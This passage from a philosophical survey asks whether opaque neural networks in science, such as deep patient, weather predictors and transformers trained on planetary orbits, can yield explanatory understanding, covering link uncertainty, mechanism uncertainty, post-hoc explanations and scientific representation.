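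They also doubt that deep patient offers a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan says the network shows how it is possible to predict many diseases from medical records. That is a fact about prediction, whereas Schelling's model describes how segregation itself could arise.

Other networks, such as language models, may do better. Some linguists hold that children could not learn certain constructions from the sentences they hear unless part of grammar were innate. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that experiments with language models can challenge such claims. If a model without built-in grammar learned one of these constructions from about as much language as a child hears, it would show one way the construction could be learned, but not that children learn it that way. The same work leaves open whether reducing link uncertainty is enough for explanatory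 understanding.

### Goals, functions and prompted explanations

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan (2022) defends the argument against Shech and Tamir. The paper does not mention Räz and Beisbart, but parts of its defence bear on their objections. In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir argue that directly studying a network's hidden layers can improve people's understanding of its target. They distinguish details that never matter, such as the colour of a map's ink, from those that can matter to the target, such as which places the map connects.

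Sullivan answers that whether a detail matters always depends on what people want to understand, and that it is important to distinguish an algorithm's goal from how it reaches that goal. A program that draws a map of the New York subway must show correctly which stations are connected, but people who use the map do not need to know how the program does this. Scientists must know what a network's goal is, and they usually do.

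This does not answer the objection about factorials, because knowing a network's goal is much less than knowing its function. The goal "calculate 7!" determines the answer, but the goal "predict schizophrenia" leaves open how the prediction should depend on a patient's record, which is what doctors would like to learn.

Sullivan's other main point is a better answer. Drawing on earlier work with Insa Lawler, Sullivan holds that a model can prompt scientists to construct an explanation without being one itself. Deep patient might suggest a possible cause of a disease, and further research would then have to show that the cause is real. If so, the network's lack of a how-actually explanation is no objection.

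But scientists have to get the suggestion out of the network. Sullivan agrees that part of the question is which aspects of a model they must know to reduce link uncertainty, and that the features the model relies on matter more than its programming language. Sullivan also accepts Shech and Tamir's point that scientists need to know less about how a network works if several interpretability methods pick out the same features. This position is fairly close to Räz and Beisbart's claim that the two kinds of ignorance cannot be separated.

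### Five conditions for explanatory understanding

Neither side had said precisely what it takes to understand why something happens with the help of a network. In 2025, Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, proposed conditions broad enough to fit most philosophical accounts of explanation:

* The person has an explanation. This is an argument that leads to a statement of what happened, leaves out irrelevant information, and does something more, such as citing a law of nature or describing a cause.
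* The explanation is true, or at least fits the data in the most important respects.
* The person accepts it.
* The person has good reasons for accepting it.
* The person can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

Beisbart applies them first to what he calls the "simple setting", where scientists train a network using little knowledge of the subject and run it to get a prediction. Weyn and colleagues did something similar in 2021. Using almost no meteorology, they trained 32 networks to predict four quantities, including temperature near the ground, across the globe. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model.

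Suppose that such a network takes today's weather x and predicts a storm. Beisbart rewrites the prediction as an argument:

1. Today's temperature, pressure and so on have the values x.
2. Tomorrow's values depend on today's in the way the network's function f describes.
3. Tomorrow's values will therefore be f(x).

A long record of correct forecasts is good evidence for the second step. But that step is not a known law and does not name a cause or describe a mechanism. It might consist of smaller assumptions that do, so the network may contain an explanation of the storm. The scientists cannot tell whether it does, so they have no explanation to accept or reason with.

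A conventional weather simulation also involves too many calculations for anyone to follow. But its makers know that it contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and apply to many systems besides the atmosphere. Beisbart concludes that the problem with networks is that people lack a higher-level description of what the network does with information about the weather, not the opacity that Humphreys described.

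A strong link is therefore not enough, because even overwhelming evidence that a network tracks the weather correctly would not show whether it contains anything that could explain a storm. This is Beisbart's most direct argument against Sullivan, and it works against any version of link uncertainty that concerns only whether a model's outputs match the world. Beisbart thinks Sullivan's definition does not make clear whether link uncertainty is limited to that.

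Researchers have sometimes found an explanation inside a network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on observations of the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravity from it. But they had designed its connections to represent forces and had given it two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

A forecaster might also learn from long practice what a network will predict in various kinds of weather. Beisbart counts this as some objectual understanding of the weather, but not explanatory understanding, since the forecaster's skill would not be based on an explanation. If the forecaster has to rerun the network to answer each question, then at most the forecaster and the computer together understand the weather.

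Outside the simple setting, Beisbart is more optimistic. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) studied a random forest that reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when its inputs included the human influence on the Earth's energy balance. Comparing runs with and without this input can reveal a partial cause of the warming, provided that the model gets the relevant correlations right and that no other cause changes along with the one under test. The researchers need considerable knowledge of the climate to be sure that these conditions hold. But Sullivan is right, as Beisbart acknowledges, that they do not need detailed knowledge of the model's internal workings.

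### Uncertainty about mechanisms

Sullivan has continued to compare networks with Schelling's checkerboard, and argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison leads people to expect more explanation from machine-learning models than they provide. Jensen instead treats them as phenomenological models, which are firmly based on data but leave open what causes the relationships they describe.

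Physics has well-known models of this kind. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

Balmer's formula gives 656.1 nanometers for n = 3, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and 486.0 for n = 4, the wavelength of a blue-green line. Physicists were sure the formula described hydrogen, but for nearly 30 years nobody knew why it worked. In 1913, Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom. Schelling's model of segregation had the opposite problem, because its mechanism was clear but nobody knew whether it operated in real cities.

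Jensen argues that the main obstacle for scientists using machine-learning models is "mechanism uncertainty", ignorance of the causes behind the relationships a model has found. This differs from doubt about whether the relationships are real. Suppose a network finds that 300 of 1,000 people with a certain substance in their blood develop a disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 without it. The substance might cause the disease, the early disease might produce the substance, or a faulty gene might lead to both. All three explanations fit the figures, and records from another million patients would not show which is correct. But a drug that removes the substance would prevent the disease only if the first explanation is true.

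McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that in the kind of data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms typically produce almost the same observable relationships. So neither successful prediction nor a coherent explanation from a language model is enough evidence that anyone has found the mechanism.

The table compares four models by what people know about them.

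| Model | Can people state what it assumes? | Does evidence link its results to the target? | Does it contain a known mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's checkerboard in 1971 | Yes | No | Yes, a possible one |
| Balmer's formula in 1885 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conventional weather simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep patient | No | Yes, for its predictions | None that anyone has found |

Deep patient resembles Balmer's formula more than Schelling's checkerboard in the last two columns, which supports Jensen. But it differs from Balmer's formula in the first column. Bohr knew exactly which relationship to explain because the formula stated it in one line, whereas doctors who wanted to explain what deep patient has found would first have to find out what that is. Opacity therefore still matters even if mechanism uncertainty replaces link uncertainty.

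Much of the disagreement between Jensen and Sullivan is about how broadly to define a link. Sullivan says clinical trials and long-term studies, which can also identify causes, could reduce link uncertainty for deep patient. Jensen's distinction is still useful, because researchers who hear that a model has a weak link may respond by testing its predictions on more patients, which would leave its mechanism as uncertain as before.

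### When mistakes are costly

Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, revises the earlier position by taking into account what happens when scientists are wrong. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Many philosophers hold that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a true claim would bring a benefit b and a false one would do harm h. Accepting a claim with probability p is worthwhile on average only if:

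p > h / (h + b)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, any probability above 50% is enough. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the probability must be above 99%.

Sullivan argues that greater inductive risk requires stronger outside evidence for the link between a model and its target, and more transparency so that scientists can check that the model really uses the relationships they attribute to it. People have long used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Sullivan therefore demands more evidence and transparency for the network trained on dating photographs than for the one that detects melanoma. When the stakes are high, researchers should use a more reliable interpretability method even if it takes more resources.

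Inductive risk also affects the choice of data. Pierson and colleagues (2020) studied racial bias in American police stops using records of each person's race as the officer perceived it. They suggested asking people their race, or having someone else judge it from driving-licence photographs. Each method could give a different answer about bias, and a mistaken finding of no bias could prevent needed reforms. Sullivan adds that deciding which record counts as correct involves social and political views about race.

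Someone could object that the consequences of a mistake affect only whether scientists should accept an explanation, not how well they understand anything. A false theory about faces would be just as false if nobody had ever misused it. Beisbart's conditions suggest a reply. If explanatory understanding requires good reasons for accepting an explanation, and more serious consequences require better reasons, then the consequences can determine whether someone's reasons are good enough for understanding. Philosophers who think understanding doesn't require good reasons can reject this reply.

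The call for transparency is in tension with Sullivan's first argument. Sullivan reports that researchers used saliency maps to discover how much the network trained on dating photographs relied on make-up and hairstyle. So in Sullivan's clearest example of a missing link, part of the evidence that the link was missing came from examining the model.

### Where the parties stand

Sullivan, Räz and Beisbart now agree that scientists can learn about nature from networks they only partly understand, and that networks are useful for suggesting hypotheses. None of them thinks that accurate prediction explains why something happens, or that scientists could understand much with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. Jensen shares the view that researchers still have to find the causes behind a model's success.

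Sullivan and Beisbart still disagree about the network's role once researchers have found a cause, though largely over the word "provide". Suppose deep patient relies on a substance in the blood, and a trial shows that removing the substance prevents the disease. Sullivan holds that the network and the trial together provide the understanding, because the network prompted an explanation that the trial confirmed. Beisbart holds that the network supplied information that helped researchers construct an explanation, but did not provide understanding in the way a theory does.

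The disagreement about how much researchers must know about the network has practical consequences. To plan the trial, the researchers had to know at least that the network relied on the substance. Sullivan could accept this requirement and still allow the rest of the network to remain opaque. Räz and Beisbart would also want to know how the network combines the substance with other parts of the record. If the substance raised the predicted risk from 2% to 8% only in patients who took a particular drug, and few people in the trial took that drug, the researchers might find no effect and abandon a correct lead.

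## From an explanation of the model to a claim about nature

To plan a trial, doctors need to know what a network relies on, so better explanations of networks would help them. But Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate network would not show how a disease works.

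### Two checks that leave out the mechanism

Oh and Jin describe a chain of approximations:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the true relationship in nature, for example between the state of people's lungs and whether they have an infection. The trained model h approximates f, and the explanation g approximates h.

Scientists can check each arrow. They test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. But they usually want to get from g to f, that is, to conclude that something in the explanation belongs to the structure of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean the phenomenon's causes, its mechanism and what would have happened in other circumstances. The argument against the step from g to f is as follows.

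1. Reliability depends only on whether the model's outputs match the outcomes.
2. Faithfulness depends only on whether the explanation matches the model.
3. Two models can give the same outputs but work differently, so that only one of them works as the phenomenon does.
4. Both models can pass both checks perfectly.
5. Passing both checks therefore cannot show that an explanation describes the phenomenon's structure.

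The two tiny XOR networks illustrate the third step, since one computes XOR by correcting a sum and the other by taking differences. A more detailed explanation, such as an account of a network's circuits, would describe more exactly how each network works, but it would not show which of them nature resembles.

### From a shortcut to a perfect model

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. The first is the study of Covid-19 networks that relied on clues such as text printed on chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks used the markers for the left and right sides of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because positive and negative images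 came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted markers and shadows on the lungs in the same way, so people had to know about lungs and where the images came from to tell which had anything to do with the disease.

In the second case, the misleading clue works in every hospital that researchers can test. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in all of them. A network that relies on posture will get the same test results as one that relies on the lungs. A sick patient lying the way healthy patients do would reveal the difference, but the tests never include one. Researchers would have to create such a case by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a ward where staff position everyone alike. Both require knowledge of the disease or the hospital that neither check provides.

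In the last case, a model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading clues, but a second model could be equally accurate and work differently. A scientist who happened to have the model that matches nature would form a true belief about the mechanism. Oh and Jin regard this as luck, because a scientist with the other model would have equally good evidence for a false belief. They conclude that evidence cannot justify a true belief if it would be just as good were the belief false.

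This principle is too strict, because nearly all scientific evidence could exist even if the conclusion were false. The ecologist's tree might be right about all 400 test ponds and wrong about the next one, but the ecologist would still have good reason to use it. It is better to judge the two checks by how much they raise the probability that a model shares the phenomenon's structure. Suppose that out of 100 possible networks, one predicts well because it shares the structure, nine predict well in some other way, and 90 predict badly. Before any tests, a randomly chosen network has a 1% chance of sharing the structure. If it passes, the chance rises to 10%. The tests are some evidence, but more tests of the same kind cannot raise the chance above 10%, because all ten good networks would pass them.

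Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, are more optimistic. Many philosophers argue that science predicts so well because its theories are approximately true, and that its success would otherwise be a miracle. Rowbottom and colleagues think a version of this argument applies to systems such as AlphaFold2. In effect, they expect a larger share of the successful networks to represent important aspects of their targets, though test scores alone cannot show how large that share is.

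### Whether a reliable record is enough

A computational reliabilist could reply that a belief needs only a reliable source, so the model does not have to share the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but point out that a record of correct predictions does not show that the model is a reliable source of claims about mechanisms.

Reliabilists could go further and assess the whole procedure of training a network, explaining it and inferring a mechanism. If this procedure gave the right mechanism 95 times out of 100, they could count its results as justified. Researchers would have to measure that success rate by trying the procedure on systems whose mechanisms they already know. The reply may therefore succeed, but only with a kind of evidence that Oh and Jin say scientists have to add from outside, along with established theory and experiments on the phenomenon itself.

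Oh and Jin distinguish a strong reading of explanations, as accounts of how a phenomenon actually works, from a weak reading, as accounts of how it might work. Their argument rules out the strong reading unless scientists add outside evidence. The weak reading also needs some further support, because a saliency map alone gives no reason to prefer a shadow on the lung to a printed letter as a hypothesis. They count a description of a model as a serious hypothesis if it fits earlier theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested against the phenomenon. The last condition is usually easy to meet, so the argument places few limits on scientists who use networks only to find ideas.

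### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a good test of the whole procedure because physicists know the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of that of assuming the planets had not moved.

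If the transformer had learned Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. For instance, the scaled force is 0.25 when a planet is twice as far from the Sun as at its closest point. The transformer's predictions for the other points were poor.

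In a larger test on about 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched the transformer's predictions of the strength of the force. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

In this formula, the force does not depend on distance. A simple program given the true masses and distances produced Newton's law for all five samples.

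The larger test was harder for the transformer than for that program. A planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data, enough for a physicist who knew the inverse-square law to calculate the rest. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again found a nonsensical law. Together with the test on our own solar system, these results are good evidence that the transformer did not use Newton's law when it learned new tasks, though it may still have learned something true about orbits.

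### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random numbers, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its numbers had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions, the transformer could not calculate distances well enough to apply an inverse-square law.

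Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller transformers on ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the transformers learned to keep small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions a transformer could use.

With 100 positions, the transformer's internal values encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation because, over a short time step Δt:

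next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the units Liu and colleagues used, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1. With a time step of 0.2, gravity moves the planet's next position 0.04 closer to the sun than the straight line would put it.

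These transformers closely resemble Oh and Jin's pair of equally accurate models that work differently. Both kinds predict orbits, but a faithful explanation would mention ellipses for one and forces for the other. Someone looking for a mechanism who chose by accuracy would pick the wrong kind, because the transformers with longer memories, which use ellipses, predicted better over many steps. A single planet does follow an ellipse, but the ellipse does not explain why.

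Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's laws relate a planet's next position to its last two. They also probed the transformers for quantities that physicists had already defined. As they acknowledge, this method requires people to know in advance what to look for. Probing also cannot show that a network uses the information found in it.

### Newton's law from a network with physics built in

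The solar-system experiment that Beisbart discussed did produce Newton's law. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of NASA data giving the position and velocity of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour. They connected every body to every other in a network, which made 465 pairs. For each pair, the same small neural network took the displacement between the two bodies and returned a vector that served as the force.

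When the network returned a force on one body, the program gave the other body an equal and opposite force, as Newton's third law requires. To apply the second law, the program divided the total force on each body by a number that it adjusted during training and that served as the body's mass. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole system at random during training, so that the network would not treat any direction as special.

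The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, and the masses it estimated were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then ran a symbolic regression on the part of the network that computed forces. Among more than 100 million candidate formulas, Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. When they replaced the neural network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network had.

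The table lists what the researchers in each experiment supplied besides the data.

| Experiment | Data | Assumptions about the physics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Simulated solar systems | Almost none | Accurate orbits, no consistent law of force |
| Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Simulated single planets | Space is continuous | Accurate orbits, encoded as ellipses |
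| Liu and colleagues, two positions | Simulated single planets | Space is continuous, and only the last two positions matter | Less accurate orbits, encoded as forces |
| Lemos and colleagues | Observations of 31 bodies | Newton's second and third laws, no special place or direction, simple formulas | Newton's law of gravity and the masses |

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can discover a theory without some prior constraints. Oh and Jin argue that if a model with such constraints seems to reveal a phenomenon's structure, its designers put that structure there. That claim is too strong for the orbit experiment, as is Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out". Newton's second and third laws don't specify how a force depends on distance. A force that grew with distance, like the pull of a stretched spring, would be consistent with both. The researchers supplied the idea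 that pairs of bodies exert forces on each other, and the form of the force came from the data.

Oh and Jin also argue that a constraint applies only down to a certain level of detail. Below that level, the model can still work quite differently from the phenomenon. For example, the orbit network calculated each force with three layers of 128 units, although nothing in the solar system corresponds to those units. This mismatch did not affect the claim Lemos and colleagues made, which was only about the force and not about how the network calculated it.

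### The whole model as an estimate

Scientists who lack a theory to build in can still learn something about the world from a network if they ask a more modest question. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain how, using data on the grades of students in Portuguese schools, which run from 0 to 20. They start with a linear model:

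maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Each number in this model stands for something about the students. For example, 10.46 is the expected maths grade of a student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55. A neural network using all the available information about the students cut the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights have no such meaning.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose to interpret the network as a whole instead. Statistical theory specifies what a perfect model would return. If the aim is to minimise the squared error, it is the average maths grade of all students with the characteristics x, written m(x). A trained network is an estimate of m. Researchers can therefore use it to answer any question they could answer with m and some knowledge of which characteristics occur together. For example, to find the expected maths grade of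 students with a Portuguese grade of p, they calculate:

E[maths grade | Portuguese grade = p] = the average of m(x) over students whose Portuguese grade is p

Freiesleben and colleagues call such a calculation a property descriptor. In their example, the resulting curve rose mostly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17.

Freiesleben and colleagues also estimated how far the curve might be from the truth. It can be wrong because the trained network differs from the perfect model and because the data include a limited number of students to average over. By training and evaluating repeatedly on resampled data, they obtained a range for each point on the curve. The ranges were narrow between 8 and 17 and wide elsewhere, where there were few students, and most of the uncertainty came from the network. But the ranges are correct only if the training method would produce the perfect model on average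 over many datasets, which nobody can test.

The average must also come from realistic cases. An engineer looking for faults in the network may test it on students who could not exist, but its outputs for them are not evidence about real students. Many common explanation methods use such artificial cases, so researchers who want to study nature have to choose methods that avoid them.

This proposal limits what follows from Oh and Jin's argument. A faithful description of an accurate model can support a claim about the world without knowledge of mechanisms, as long as the claim is only about which things are associated. Oh and Jin do not count such regularities as structure, so the two positions are compatible.

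### Why an association is not yet a cause

Suppose that a network predicts a maths grade of 13 for students who study a lot and 9 for those who don't, whatever their Portuguese grade. Of the students with a Portuguese grade of 12, 60% study a lot, compared with 90% of those with a grade of 15. The property descriptor gives expected maths grades of 11.4 for the first group and 12.6 for the second. This difference of 1.2 points correctly describes how maths grades vary with Portuguese grades.

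The 1.2-point difference may be the wrong estimate of how much tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades. If studying raises both grades, and nothing else connects them, tutoring would have no effect on maths. Researchers who assumed this could average the predictions over all students instead of only those with a given Portuguese grade. If 75% of all students study a lot, the expected maths grade is then 12 at both levels of Portuguese, so the estimated effect is zero. But if better Portuguese leads students to study more, tutoring might raise their maths grades, and the 1.2 points could be a real effect. This is what Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty, and only an assumption about causes or an experiment can resolve it.

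Freiesleben and colleagues allow causal conclusions when, for example, researchers have measured the right common causes or the training data include experiments. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, similarly argues that machine learning can provide causal explanations when scientists use models built for causal inference, but not when they use standard predictive models.

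### Whether networks represent anything

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a whole network can represent a phenomenon even if its parts represent nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether networks represent phenomena at all. According to one argument, a model must resemble a phenomenon to represent it, and networks do not resemble the phenomena they model, so they cannot represent those phenomena or help people understand them. The melanoma network, for example, works on photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and turned into lists of colour values, which are not much like a mole.

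Sullivan rejects this argument using the philosopher James Nguyen's account, in which a model represents its target if some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours looks less like him than an ordinary one, but people can learn the same things from it if they know the colours are inverted. Sullivan thinks networks need two translations. An interpretability method translates the melanoma network's weights into features such as differences in pigment, and a second key translates those features into the claim that such differences may indicate melanoma. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) also holds that networks represent their targets and are best understood as highly idealised models.

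The comparison with the photograph leaves out the difficulty of finding the key. People can read the inverted photograph because they know what someone did to it, whereas researchers have to discover the second key for a network, and Sullivan accepts that they may fail. In the Covid-19 study, a key that translated printed markers into signs of infection would have produced a false claim, and nothing in the network indicated that such a key would be wrong. The mere existence of a key doesn't help scientists either, because a complicated enough key could translate a list of random digits into true claims about moles. Scientists need grounds for using a particular key, and those grounds come from outside the network.

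Sullivan's second answer, for people who reject Nguyen's account, is that idealised models can be useful even if they do not represent anything. On this view, scientists should ask which of a network's idealisations cause problems, instead of trying to make the network more like its target. A simple network that treats its inputs as independent, for example, may work well for some diseases and badly for others.

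Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that Sullivan overlooks how differently scientists use the two kinds of model. Users of Schelling's checkerboard reason about people by reasoning about coins, whereas users of a typical network only run it and read off the answer. Kieval concludes that such networks do not represent their targets on any theory that requires scientists to match parts of a model with parts of the world.

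Other theories, called deflationary, require only that scientists be justified in drawing conclusions about the target from the model. Kieval argues that if this justification must include giving meaning to the model's parts, typical networks still fail, but if any way of drawing conclusions about one thing from another is enough, the notion of representation becomes almost empty.

Kieval's solution is to look at how people design networks. AlphaFold2 contains layers based on the triangle inequality. If one amino acid in a protein is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 6 from a third, then the first and third can be at most 11 apart. Kieval argues that when designers build in such knowledge, they have some reason to expect the network to learn real features of proteins, even if nobody can say what the network's parts mean.

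The orbit experiments partly support this view. Lemos and colleagues built the most physics into their model and found the law, while the standard transformer that Vafa and colleagues used did not find it. But the transformers that encoded ellipses captured something true about orbits with only very general help, such as continuous coordinates. Kieval claims that networks represent their targets only when their design draws on theory, and also that standard designs provide weaker grounds for conclusions. The second claim fits the experiments better because it treats theory's contribution as a matter of degree.

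Sullivan and Kieval agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think scientists have to supplement a network's weights with knowledge of the target. In Sullivan's account, they add it when they interpret the network, and in Kieval's, when they design it. Calling a network a representation would not settle what kind of knowledge it provides. The triangle inequality, for example, holds for any three points in space, so building it into AlphaFold2 helps exclude impossible shapes but gives biologists no reason to think the network has learned which forces fold a protein.
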